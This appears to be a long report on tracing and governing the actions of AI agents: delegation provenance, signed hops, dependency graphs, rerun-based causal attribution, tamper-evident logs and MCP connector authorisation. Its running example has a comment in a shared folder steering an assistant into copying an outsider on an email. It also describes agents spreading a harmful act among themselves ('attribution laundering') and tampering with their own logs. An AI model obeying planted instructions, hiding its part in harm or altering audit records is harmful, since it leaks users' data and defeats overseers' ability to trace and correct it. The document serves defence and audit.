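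Chains of agents also lose information when one agent summarises another's work. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses another developer's component to call a service. The log names agent B but not agent A, which started the task. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain. *SARC* (2026) recommends that the main agent's log include the full identity and authority of each agent it used, because an entry such as "the agent decided X" does not show who decided.

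### Recording who acted for whom

PROV is a standard vocabulary for describing where something came from, published by the World Wide Web Consortium in 2013. It describes entities such as files, activities such as tool calls, and agents, which can be people or software. If the assistant had passed the email to a separate mail agent, a PROV record could include these statements:

```
actedOnBehalfOf(mail-agent, assistant-3)
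actedOnBehalfOf(assistant-3, user)
wasAssociatedWith(c-502, mail-agent)
used(c-502, summary-final.pdf)
wasGeneratedBy(m-77, c-502)
```

The last line connects the message to the call, the third connects the call to the mail agent, and the first two lead back to the user. Surapani and colleagues point out that following the "acted on behalf of" links reconstructs the delegation chain. PROV standardises these statements but does not guarantee that they are true, so if the assistant writes the record, it can claim to have acted for someone who never gave it the task.

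The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) adds signatures to make such records harder to forge. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a token that travels with the task. Dalugoda works at the security company Helixar and has submitted the design as an Internet-Draft.

1. The user authorises a task, and an issuer creates a token that identifies her, the session and the expiry time. The token also states what she wants in ordinary language, such as "Send the approved summary to Alice". The issuer signs all of this.
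2. Each time an agent takes on the task, the token gains a new entry, called a hop. The hop contains a sequence number, the agent's name, the time and a summary of the action.
3. A signature on the hop covers everything before it:

   σₙ = Sign(k, [σ₀, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁, hₙ])

Here k is the signing key, σ₀ is the signature from step 1, h₁ to hₙ₋₁ are the earlier hops with their signatures, and hₙ is the new hop, which is not yet signed.
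4. Anyone who receives the token can check the expiry time, the session, the order of the hops and every signature offline, using only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time.

If someone alters an earlier hop, its signature and all the later ones fail. But no later signature covers the last hop, so someone could delete it and leave a shorter chain that passes the same checks.

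In version 0.1, every signature uses the issuer's key, so the signature on a hop proves that someone with that key signed it, not that the named agent did. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version. Even then, an agent misled by the comment in the shared folder could sign a genuine hop with the summary "Sent the file to Alice" and omit the outside address. Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol cannot detect this.

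Dalugoda cites a 2025 index of 30 deployed agent systems in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

### Dependency graphs

PROV's delegation links and HDP's hops show who passed on the task. An investigator also needs to know what material could have led to the second recipient. A system called PCAS records a graph of dependencies as each step runs. FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues, checks calls against a similar graph and appears to be a later version of PCAS.

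An investigator would start at the email and follow the graph backwards to the user's request, the directory entry and the comment. The graph can rule out a document the assistant opened only after sending the email. It records only possible influence, so it cannot show which of the earlier inputs changed the model's output.

The published measurements cover enforcement, not how often the graph leads an investigator to the right cause. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS raised agents' compliance with policies from 48% to 93%. In Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service tests, FORGE took less than a millisecond to decide on a typical call. Total runtime rose by about 6% on AgentDojo, but by 35–104% in a smaller test of information-flow policies, partly because agents made further attempts after FORGE blocked them.

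### What a signature proves

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-repudiation, which is evidence that stops someone from credibly denying what they did. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that a signature came from whoever held the private key, and existing cryptography can do this reliably. Intent non-repudiation would prove that a person understood and wanted a particular effect, and nobody knows how to achieve it.

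Suppose a user signs the instruction "Send the approved summary to Alice", and a language model turns it into a call that adds an outsider as a second recipient. A stronger signature, or an additional one from each agent, would make it more certain that the user signed those words and that the call passed through those agents. Neither would be evidence of whether she wanted the outsider to have the summary, because she signed only the instruction and the model added the second recipient later.

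Even if she had signed the complete email, as SUDP requires, she might have overlooked the second address or not known that it belonged to an outsider. The signed data does not include what she understood, so no cryptographic method can verify it.

Surapani and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap either by having a person approve each consequential action or by using formal methods to show that the final call must fall within the original instruction. The second approach needs an instruction precise enough to check, and "the approved summary" is not precise enough until someone has specified the file.

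### Evidence of what the user meant

With no direct proof of intent, an investigator has to weigh several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | In this case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | She named Alice and nobody else | Requests often leave out details the user takes for granted |
| The approval record | She approved the email at 09:39 | The prompt may not have displayed the second address |
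| The sources the agent read | The address appears in a comment | The agent may have read a source without acting on it |
| The model's stated reasoning | "The project requires a copy to this address" | The explanation may not reflect what determined the call |

The user's request is the best starting point because it is in her own words and no document in the folder could have altered it. It is strong evidence that she wanted Alice to receive the summary, but weaker evidence that she wanted nobody else to receive it. The approval record would be more useful if the host had saved the approval prompt exactly as she saw it. Because it didn't, the message she approved may have shown only one recipient.

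The comment suggests where the outside address came from, but the company also needs the file service's record of who posted the comment. If the user had posted it herself, it would be evidence that she wanted the copy sent.

Different parts of one call can have different origins. In an example from *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), an agent cancels a flight reservation. Its decision rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from her earlier request. The paper therefore has the investigator start with a question about the call rather than ask for its single most important source. In the email example, the user's request explains why the assistant sent a message, and the comment may explain why the message had a second recipient.

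### Testing what caused a call

*AgentSentry* (2026) notes that examining outside content alone is not enough, because an action the content may have induced could also be a legitimate way to continue the user's task. Its method instead reruns the agent from a saved point under controlled changes. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether the user's task would still justify a tool call if outside material could supply facts but could not direct the agent. Both defences apply their tests before a call runs, but an investigator could use the same reasoning afterwards.

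Sardianos and colleagues give a formula for the effect of removing something from a recorded run:

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm with X removed)

Suppose the assistant copies in the outsider in 19 of 20 reruns with the comment and 1 of 20 without it. The effect is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is strong evidence that the comment caused the disclosure.

This test can fail if the harm has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two agents both read the comment, and either would send the file if the other did not. Removing one agent changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero. Sardianos and colleagues warn that agents could exploit this by spreading a harmful act among themselves, which they call attribution laundering. They propose comparing the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of their separate effects:

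ρ = [v(all) − Σ v(each)] ÷ v(all)

- With two interchangeable agents, ρ = (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1. The harm came from the combination, and neither agent was decisive alone.
- If each agent had to complete a different step, removing either would prevent the harm, so ρ = (1 − 2) ÷ 1 = −1.

Nobody has yet calibrated this measure. Agents that a company duplicates for reliability would also score close to 1, so a high score is not evidence of bad faith.

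Reruns also require the original model version, its settings and every tool result. A provider may change a hosted model without notice, and Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim if the original conditions cannot be reproduced. A successful rerun can show whether the comment caused the email, but not whether the user would have welcomed the email.

The model's own explanation is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. Sardianos and colleagues record it but do not use it to support causal claims. They cite 2023 research that found models' explanations do not always reflect what determined their answers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* reported decreased monitorability, meaning that the model's reasoning had become a less reliable way to detect misbehaviour.

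### A test with saved agent logs

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can attribute an agent's action from its logs. They used 64 saved runs from AgentDojo's simulated bank. Before each call, the agents were supposed to list the inputs they relied on, using short identifiers such as `in-3`.

Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as investigators. For a value such as an account number, they had to find the earlier records that contained it and then identify which of those the agent had cited:

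supported sources = records containing the value ∩ records the agent cited

To work out the second set, an investigator needs a table that links `in-3` to a particular record. Yun and colleagues removed this table in some conditions. Without the table, the correct answer in 28 of the 64 cases was that the evidence was insufficient.

| Result in those 28 cases | Luna | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Named a source without the table | 21 | 26 |
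| Of those, happened to be right | 12 | 22 |
| Gave a correct, supported answer with the table | 21 | 24 |

Sonnet correctly found every record that contained the value but wrongly assumed that the agent had cited those records. Most of its guesses were right, so a test that scored only the final answer would have missed the problem. Asking a second model would not reliably have exposed it either, because the two models gave the same unsupported but correct answer in 11 of the 64 cases.

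A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers answered all 64 cases correctly, with or without the table. For questions of this kind, a company would do better to save the table and use ordinary software. The test involved no human investigators, and it covered only what the agents cited, not what influenced them or what the user meant.

Yun and colleagues applied fixed authorisation rules to the larger set of 694 completed runs behind the study. The rules classified 23 runs as incidents and 394 as harmless, but left the other 277 (40%) unresolved. Only three of the incidents had a recorded link between the harmful action and a relevant earlier input. In the one case where the input could be removed for a test, the harmful action did not recur in two reruns with the input or in two without it, so the test did not show whether the input had caused the action.

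### Protecting the record from the agent

If the assistant can edit the host's log, an attacker who controls the assistant can remove the evidence. Sardianos and colleagues describe the record of a multi-agent incident as "produced by the suspects". They propose that separate components create the record when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task.

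A hash chain makes later changes detectable:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is a new log entry, cₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, and H is a hash function. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the company must regularly publish the latest hash somewhere that person cannot alter it.

A hash chain shows whether anyone has changed the entries, but not whether the log is complete. Sardianos and colleagues therefore number the events on each channel. If the log contains entries 41, 42 and 44 for a channel, an investigator knows that 43 is missing. The numbering does not reveal calls that bypass the recorder, because the recorder never numbers them.

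Comparing logs held by different parties can reveal some of these calls. If the mail service has a record of `m-77` but the gateway has no matching entry, either the email bypassed the gateway or the gateway's log is incomplete. Records outside the attacker's control also helped in the Salesloft Drift theft, where the thieves deleted their query jobs but Salesforce's logs survived.

Sardianos and colleagues propose limiting what an investigation may conclude according to the strength of its evidence.

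| Evidence | Strongest permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| An account based on events that occurred together | A hypothesis |
| A protected log with checks for changes and omissions | What the log recorded |
| The same, with reruns that test the cause | What caused the harm |
| The same, confirmed by independent records from another organisation | Which person or organisation the action traces back to |

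By this standard, a company with only its own host and gateway logs should not name the user as responsible for the disclosure. HANSARD is a design without test results, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether a busy system could handle the recording and the reruns. Many existing logs offer less protection. AgenticRei's log, for example, accepts only new entries but cannot reveal tampering.

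### The privacy cost of full logs

The evidence most useful for establishing intent is also the most private. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may contain the user's whole task, the model's intermediate reasoning, details of tokens and personal data from documents. An attacker who stole the log might learn more from it than from the summary itself.

One option is to record less. AgenticRei logs the names of attributes but not their values, so its log might show that a call had a recipient but not who it was. Mishra and Sharad's gateway records the kind of action and resource without storing prompts or message text. Its log can show that a task shared a confidential document externally, but not whether the user's request called for sharing it.

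Replacing private values in a log with hashes offers only partial protection, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but the investigator then needs access to the key.

Removing data later can also destroy evidence. If someone removes the user's identity from an HDP token to protect her privacy, the issuer's signature no longer verifies. It is better to chain only hashes of the entries and store the contents separately, encrypted and with restricted access. The company can then delete the contents on schedule without breaking the chain. Sardianos and colleagues recommend keeping the hashes for years, since they take up little space. The hashes could not restore a deleted entry, but they could authenticate a copy that someone else had kept.

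### Traceability in practice and in law

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. Some of the other 72% may be able to do so in part of their systems. Surapani and colleagues do not give the sample size alongside the figure, and they qualify it with "if representative". Strata sells identity software and could benefit from concern about this problem.

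A concept paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, names non-repudiation and the integrity of audit records as gaps and calls for logs that agents cannot tamper with. It also says that existing company audit systems do not suit delegation among several agents, though as a concept paper it does not require anyone to change them.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires only high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. An office assistant that emails summaries would not normally be high-risk, but an agent that assesses job applicants might be. Article 6 exempts some systems in sensitive fields if they perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never if they profile people.

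These duties do not yet apply. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act specifies results such as traceability and human oversight but leaves the technical design to companies. It does not require `act` claims, signed hops or hash chains. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep logs for at least six months, which Sardianos and colleagues consider short compared with how long intruders can remain undetected and how long lawsuits take. The Act also assumes that each operator controls its own logs. If the assistant, the mail agent and the mail service belonged to three companies, each could keep its records for the required period and still be unable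 to reconstruct the whole chain.

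## Managing connectors across an organisation

A company can revoke a connector's tokens or collect its logs only if it knows employees are using it. The user in the example linked the mail connector to her assistant herself, months before the email to Alice. Perhaps nobody else in the company considered whether the connector should be able to send mail, or when it should lose access.

### From request to removal

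Anthropic's course for Claude administrators assigns some of these decisions to specific roles. An access owner receives requests for new connectors, and a data-risk owner approves any access that lets Claude change data. The table below extends this division of work to every stage of the mail connector's life.

| Step | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Which team needs the connector, and for what work | The team's manager, who applies to the access owner |
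| Discovery | Whether employees have already connected it or something similar | The security team |
| Review | Who runs it, which scopes it requests and where the data goes | The security team |
| Approval | Whether to make it available in the company | The agent platform's administrator |
| Permitted operations | Whether it may send mail or only read it | The data-risk owner |
| Assignment | Which groups get it | The platform or identity administrator |
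| Re-review | Whether a new version or use changes the earlier decisions | The security team and the data-risk owner |
| Withdrawal | When to remove it and cancel its grants | The access owner and the mail service's administrator |

In the course's example, a company gives every group read-only access to its shared drive and wiki. Only engineers may write to the ticket tracker, because they file tickets all day, but engineers who work on payments may only read it. Anthropic suggests that most organisations start with read-only access and add write access when a team's work requires it. A read-only mail connector could not have sent the summary, but it would still let the assistant read confidential mail, which the assistant could then send out through another connector.

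Approval sometimes takes two administrators. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, some Outlook actions in ChatGPT need permissions that only an administrator of Entra, Microsoft's identity service, can grant for the whole organisation. The ChatGPT administrator prepares the request, and the Entra administrator can accept or cancel it but cannot remove individual permissions at that point. Accepting the request does not enable any actions in ChatGPT or connect any employee's account.

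### Why the identity provider misses a connection

The company's identity provider may have no record of the mail connector, even though the user logged in there while setting the connector up.

1. The user asks her assistant to connect to the mail service.
2. The mail service sends her browser to the company's identity provider.
3. She logs in, and the identity provider records a sign-in to the mail service.
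4. The mail service asks whether the connector may send mail for her, and she agrees.
5. The mail service's own authorisation server issues a token to the connector.

The identity provider is not involved in the last two steps, and it logs the same entry as it would if she had opened her inbox. An IETF draft describes these links between applications as invisible to the identity provider.

The arrangement also complicates an employee's departure. Disabling her login at the identity provider stops her from signing in again, but the connector uses a refresh token from the mail service instead of signing in. That token may keep working until someone suspends her mail account or revokes the grant there.

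### Enterprise-managed authorisation, message by message

Enterprise-managed authorisation is an optional extension to MCP in which the identity provider decides whether an agent application may connect. It uses a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines the format, which Okta markets as Cross App Access.

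To prepare the connection, one administrator uses the identity provider's settings to choose which groups may use the mail connector. Another configures the connector's authorisation server to trust that identity provider for this company. The messages then follow the sequence in the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*.

1. The user logs in to the assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant's MCP client an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
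2. The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG for the mail connector.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, which may depend on her groups, her role or conditions on her access. If the policy forbids the connection, the client gets an error and the exchange ends.
4. Otherwise, the identity provider returns an ID-JAG.
5. The client sends the ID-JAG to the connector's authorisation server.
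6. That server validates the ID-JAG and returns an access token.
7. The client sends the access token with each call to the connector.

The user never sees a consent screen for the connector. For her mail connector, the contents of the ID-JAG might be:

```
{
  "iss": "idp.example.com",              // company's identity provider
  "sub": "employee-4417",                // the user
  "email": "user@example.com",
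  "client_id": "assistant-host",         // application that may connect
  "aud": "auth.connector.example",       // server that should accept this
  "resource": "connector.example/mail",  // connector it may reach
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "jti": "a81f...07",                    // identifier that works only once
  "exp": 1791363900                      // expires 09:05
}
```

The response in step 4 can mislead developers. As Chi points out in *ID token vs ID-JAG vs MCP access token*, it carries the ID-JAG in a field named `access_token`, although the connector would not accept the ID-JAG as an access token. The client must first exchange it for one at the other server.

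The security of the exchange depends on the checks in step 6. Anthropic's instructions for connector developers list nine, covering the issuer, signing keys, signature, token type, audience, client, subject, times and single use. The server must refuse an ID-JAG if it cannot determine whether the ID-JAG has been used before.

Because one connector may serve many companies, the server must also work out which company an ID-JAG belongs to. Anyone who runs an identity provider can sign an ID-JAG containing any email address. A connector that accepted every correctly signed ID-JAG and looked users up by email would let one customer impersonate another's employees. Anthropic therefore tells developers to register one trusted issuer for each customer's workspace and to compare the issuer's whole address. Comparing only the host name would fail for ID-JAGs that Anthropic signs, because their issuer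 addresses differ only at the end.

These Anthropic-signed statements are in beta and suit companies whose identity provider does not support the exchange. They confirm that the user belongs to the customer's Claude organisation but do not list her groups. The decision in step 3 then rests with Anthropic and the company's Claude settings instead of its identity provider.

### What the identity provider decides

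Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes the ID-JAG as a statement that a particular user may reach a particular MCP server through a particular client. The company can therefore use one place to let the finance team use the mail connector from one approved assistant and refuse everyone else. The identity provider records each decision.

The identity provider makes that decision before the assistant proposes any email. If it issued the ID-JAG at 9:00, it neither checks nor logs a call at 9:40 that adds an outside address, so a gateway or another enforcement point still has to check the recipient. InfoQ (2026) reports the same distinction between controlling connections and controlling actions. Arcade.dev, which sells software for checking individual actions, says that no extension in MCP's authorisation repository performed such checks as of June 2026.

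The exchange also ends at the connector, so the ID-JAG does not control how the connector gets its separate token for the mail service or how long that token lasts.

Central control shortens access after someone leaves. Claude does not use refresh tokens from this exchange, so it needs a new ID-JAG whenever its access token expires, and the identity provider can then apply the current policy. Anthropic warns that existing access tokens stay valid until they expire. With one-hour tokens, a dismissed employee's assistant could keep sending mail for up to an hour. Model Context Protocol describes revocation at the identity provider as immediate, which is true only for new tokens.

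Shorter tokens narrow this gap. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026) summarises a test that combined Okta with Amazon's AgentCore service. After an administrator removed a user's access to the agent, Okta refused new requests within about a second, and existing tokens expired within five minutes. The token exchange added about 0.6 seconds to a request of roughly 30 seconds. AI agents wrote this summary, so the figures should be checked against the original test.

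### Status and adoption

MCP's maintainers declared the extension stable on 18 June 2026 (Carleton, 2026, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*). The ID-JAG format the extension uses is less settled. In May it was a draft on its fourth numbered revision. The IETF's OAuth working group had adopted it, but the IETF had not approved it as a standard.

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Claude and Visual Studio Code were the first clients, and the first connectors came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Claude's version began in beta. Its general release added Datadog, Notion and Slack, according to WorkOS, which sells identity software to application developers. SC Media's *No more blind trust* counts 25 early adopters of Cross App Access, including agents, business applications and infrastructure companies. These figures cover products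 that support the exchange and don't measure how many companies use it.

There is less evidence from customers. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* names HubSpot, Ramp and Webflow among the first organisations to adopt central authorisation, and quotes an engineer who connected 2,000 employees through Okta. The quotation comes from launch publicity and concerns ease of setup, not whether the company prevented any unauthorised access.

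By September, developers could also use the exchange with Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, as Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* explains. In November, Okta opened its agent products to companies that keep employee and agent identities with other providers, such as Ping, Descope and Oracle, according to クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026).

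### Administrator controls in Claude and ChatGPT

The agent platform has its own settings, whichever way the connector gets its token. Claude and ChatGPT offer administrators broadly similar controls.

| Control | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Make a connector available | An owner adds it for the organisation | On by default in Business; new ones generally off in Enterprise and Edu |
| Choose who gets it | Owners assign it to groups through roles | Enterprise and Edu administrators assign it to roles; Business has one setting for everyone |
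| Separate reads from writes | Owners can block a connector's write and delete tools | Administrators enable read and write actions separately |
| Restrict one action | Owners allow, block or require approval for each write or delete tool | Administrators enable or disable single actions |
| Ask the user first | In Cowork, users approve write tools for each task by default | Administrators choose whether ChatGPT asks about every action, all changes or only riskier actions |

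Some connectors do not support the finer controls on either platform. The settings in the table apply to a whole action, not to its arguments, so none of them can restrict the mail connector to Alice's address.

Cowork, the version of Claude for longer office tasks, does not require approval for tools that only read. According to Anthropic, it identifies these tools from labels supplied by the connector, and most custom connectors supply none. Cowork treats every tool on an unlabelled connector as able to write, so searching the company directory needs approval just as sending an email does. This default is safer but produces more approval prompts. A wrong label is more dangerous than a missing one, because a tool that deletes mail could run without approval if its developer had marked it as read-only.

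In ChatGPT, the settings that control when users must approve a connector's actions apply to conversations but not to Workspace Agents, which employees build for others to use. Each agent's builder chooses its actions and decides when users must approve them. An agent could therefore make changes without asking the user, even if an administrator requires approval for every change made through the same connector in conversations.

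An empty list in ChatGPT can also either allow everything or block everything, depending on the setting. An empty list of permitted email domains lets employees connect accounts from any domain, while an empty list of permitted Google shared drives blocks all of them. OpenAI recommends testing one permitted item and one restricted item after each change, which would expose a wrong assumption about what an empty list does.

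OpenAI's September version of the same page describes a Compliance Platform that lets eligible Enterprise and Edu customers export activity records. Business customers do not have this platform. The records can include requests to a connected application, the responses, and the times when users connected or disconnected accounts. Coverage varies between applications, so a company needs to test the export for its mail connector before an incident. With enterprise-managed authorisation, the identity provider also keeps a record, but only of who could connect.

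### Changes after approval

Suppose the security team approves a mail connector whose `send_message` tool accepts one recipient and an attachment. The connector's developer can later change it in at least three ways:

- add a new tool, such as one that forwards a whole mailbox
- change the definition of `send_message`, for example by adding a blind-copy field or new instructions for the model
- change the code on the server, so that the same tool also stores a copy of every message

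The connector keeps its name and its place on the approved list after each change. Security researchers call a harmful change of this kind a rug pull.

For supported applications, ChatGPT administrators can choose whether ChatGPT enables all new actions, only new read actions or none. This matters because an application can gain actions after a company has approved it. For example, OpenAI moved actions for Docs, Sheets and Slides into the Google Drive application, so an application that a company had approved for files could now also work inside documents. The added actions were off by default for Enterprise and Edu customers but on by default for Business customers.

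A policy on new actions doesn't cover changes to the definitions of existing ones. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed in 2025, adds signatures and version numbers to definitions so that software can detect these changes.

1. The developer writes a definition that includes the tool's description, its arguments, the permissions it needs and a version number, then signs it.
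2. The agent application verifies the signature with the developer's public key, so an impostor cannot offer a tool under the developer's name.
3. Someone reviews and approves the definition, and the application stores a record of the approved version.
4. Before using the tool again, the application compares the current definition with that record.
5. If they differ, the application asks for approval again before the tool can run.

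For the mail connector, the comparison in step 4 might look like this:

```
            tool           version   hash of definition
approved    send_message   1.4       7c1e...90
offered     send_message   1.4       b02d...3f
```

The version number is the same but the hash is different, so somebody has changed the tool's definition without declaring it. The application should block the tool. A correctly signed version 1.5 would be an ordinary update that needs another review.

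Signing a connector's definition does not detect changes to the server's code. If the mail connector starts storing copies of messages, its definition can stay the same and its signature valid. Reviewers would need to retest the connector's behaviour or control the code it runs, which is easier when the company hosts the connector than when a supplier does. A signature also gives no protection if the developer becomes dishonest or loses control of the signing key.

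If a company uses 40 connectors and each changes its definitions twice a month, reviewers face 80 re-approval decisions a month. Approving changes of wording automatically would save time but is unsafe, because the wording is part of the model's input and a single added sentence could be an instruction to copy every message to another address. The company can reduce the work more safely by showing reviewers exactly what has changed and by blocking tools it doesn't need, so that later versions of those tools need no review.

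### Connectors outside the approved route

Employees can connect an agent without using the company's list. They may sign up for an outside service with a work account, as the Vercel employee did with Context.ai, or run a connector on a laptop with a key copied from a service's settings page. Such a key, often called a personal access token, works without a further login, may never expire, and may carry most of its owner's permissions.

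Supabase, which hosts databases, told Anthropic that its customers' employees could previously use its service through Claude only if they were owners of their organisation's account or if someone handed out personal access tokens to the whole team. Supabase now supports enterprise-managed authorisation as an alternative. Companies that adopt it still have to find and revoke the old tokens, because the new connection does not replace them automatically.

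Some controls limit unofficial connections. A ChatGPT Enterprise customer can ask OpenAI to stop people from linking accounts on the company's email domain to a personal ChatGPT workspace. The restriction covers a fixed list of applications, including Gmail and Slack, and does not disconnect existing links. In Claude, an administrator can require a connector to use the identity provider, which prevents employees from using personal accounts with that connector. But as of August 2026, employees could still add other connectors, according to Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*.

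Grants can also outlast the work they were created for. The attackers who breached Klue got in through a credential from an abandoned prototype. A company could reduce this risk by recording an owner, a purpose and an end date for each grant, and revoking it on that date unless the owner renews it. Job transfers need the same attention as departures, because an employee who moves from finance to marketing still has a valid account, and nothing prompts the mail service to cancel the grant she made for her old job.

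To withdraw a connector fully, a company has to do more than remove it from the agent platform. According to OpenAI, changing the policy on actions in ChatGPT does not remove consent already given at the connected service, and disabling an application does not necessarily uninstall the plugin that contains it. The company also has to revoke the grants at the connected service and any personal tokens. Anthropic advises announcing a removal first, since employees may have built routines that depend on the connector.

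Few organisations seem to keep up with this work. Material Security's survey in The Hacker News found that 45% did nothing to monitor OAuth grants at scale and another 33% relied on manual methods such as spreadsheets and occasional reviews. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, 22% used something more systematic. Yet 80% of the security leaders surveyed called unmanaged grants a critical or significant risk. The survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because it comes from a vendor and has no published sample size.

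### Costs of central control

Central control gives a company one place to set access, and it spares employees consent screens that they may accept without reading. But without those screens, users also lose a chance to notice what access an agent is about to get. Arcade.dev points out that a connector the company has already set up may be available in every conversation, including those where the user has no reason to use it. A prompt injection in any of those conversations could then try to send mail through an email connector.

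Assigning connectors by group can make this worse, because groups often give people more access than they use. Arcade.dev cites a 2026 report by Oso, an authorisation software vendor, which found that 2.4 million workers left 96% of their 3.6 billion permissions unused over 90 days. An employee may never open most of the files her group can read, but an agent acting for her could search all of them in a few minutes.

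Review also causes delay. Carleton blames the older arrangement, in which each employee authorises each connector, for pushing people towards fragile workarounds, and a slow approval queue could have the same effect. A team that can't wait for approval has a good reason to use a personal token, which the company can't see or control centrally. Approving read-only connectors for ordinary data quickly would leave reviewers more time for connectors that can modify data.

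Every managed connector comes to depend on the identity provider. If access tokens last five minutes and the provider fails, agents lose their connectors within five minutes. One-hour tokens would let many agents work through a short outage, but would also let a dismissed employee's agent continue for longer. An attacker who took over an identity administrator's account could give an agent access to many services at once.

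When managed authorisation fails, Claude can reduce disruption by asking users to sign in individually, but an administrator who allows this accepts connections that the identity provider did not approve. If a refusal under company policy also counts as a failure, users might sign in individually to get access that the identity provider has just denied them. Turning off individual sign-in is safer for connectors that can send mail or move money.

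Support for enterprise-managed authorisation is also incomplete. According to Model Context Protocol, the identity provider, the agent application and the connector's authorisation server must all implement the exchange, and an MCP group collects reports of combinations that don't work together. WorkOS adds that the connector must already accept logins from the customer's identity provider. A company will therefore probably have to run two systems for some time, with central policy for the connectors that support enterprise-managed authorisation and separate grants for the rest.
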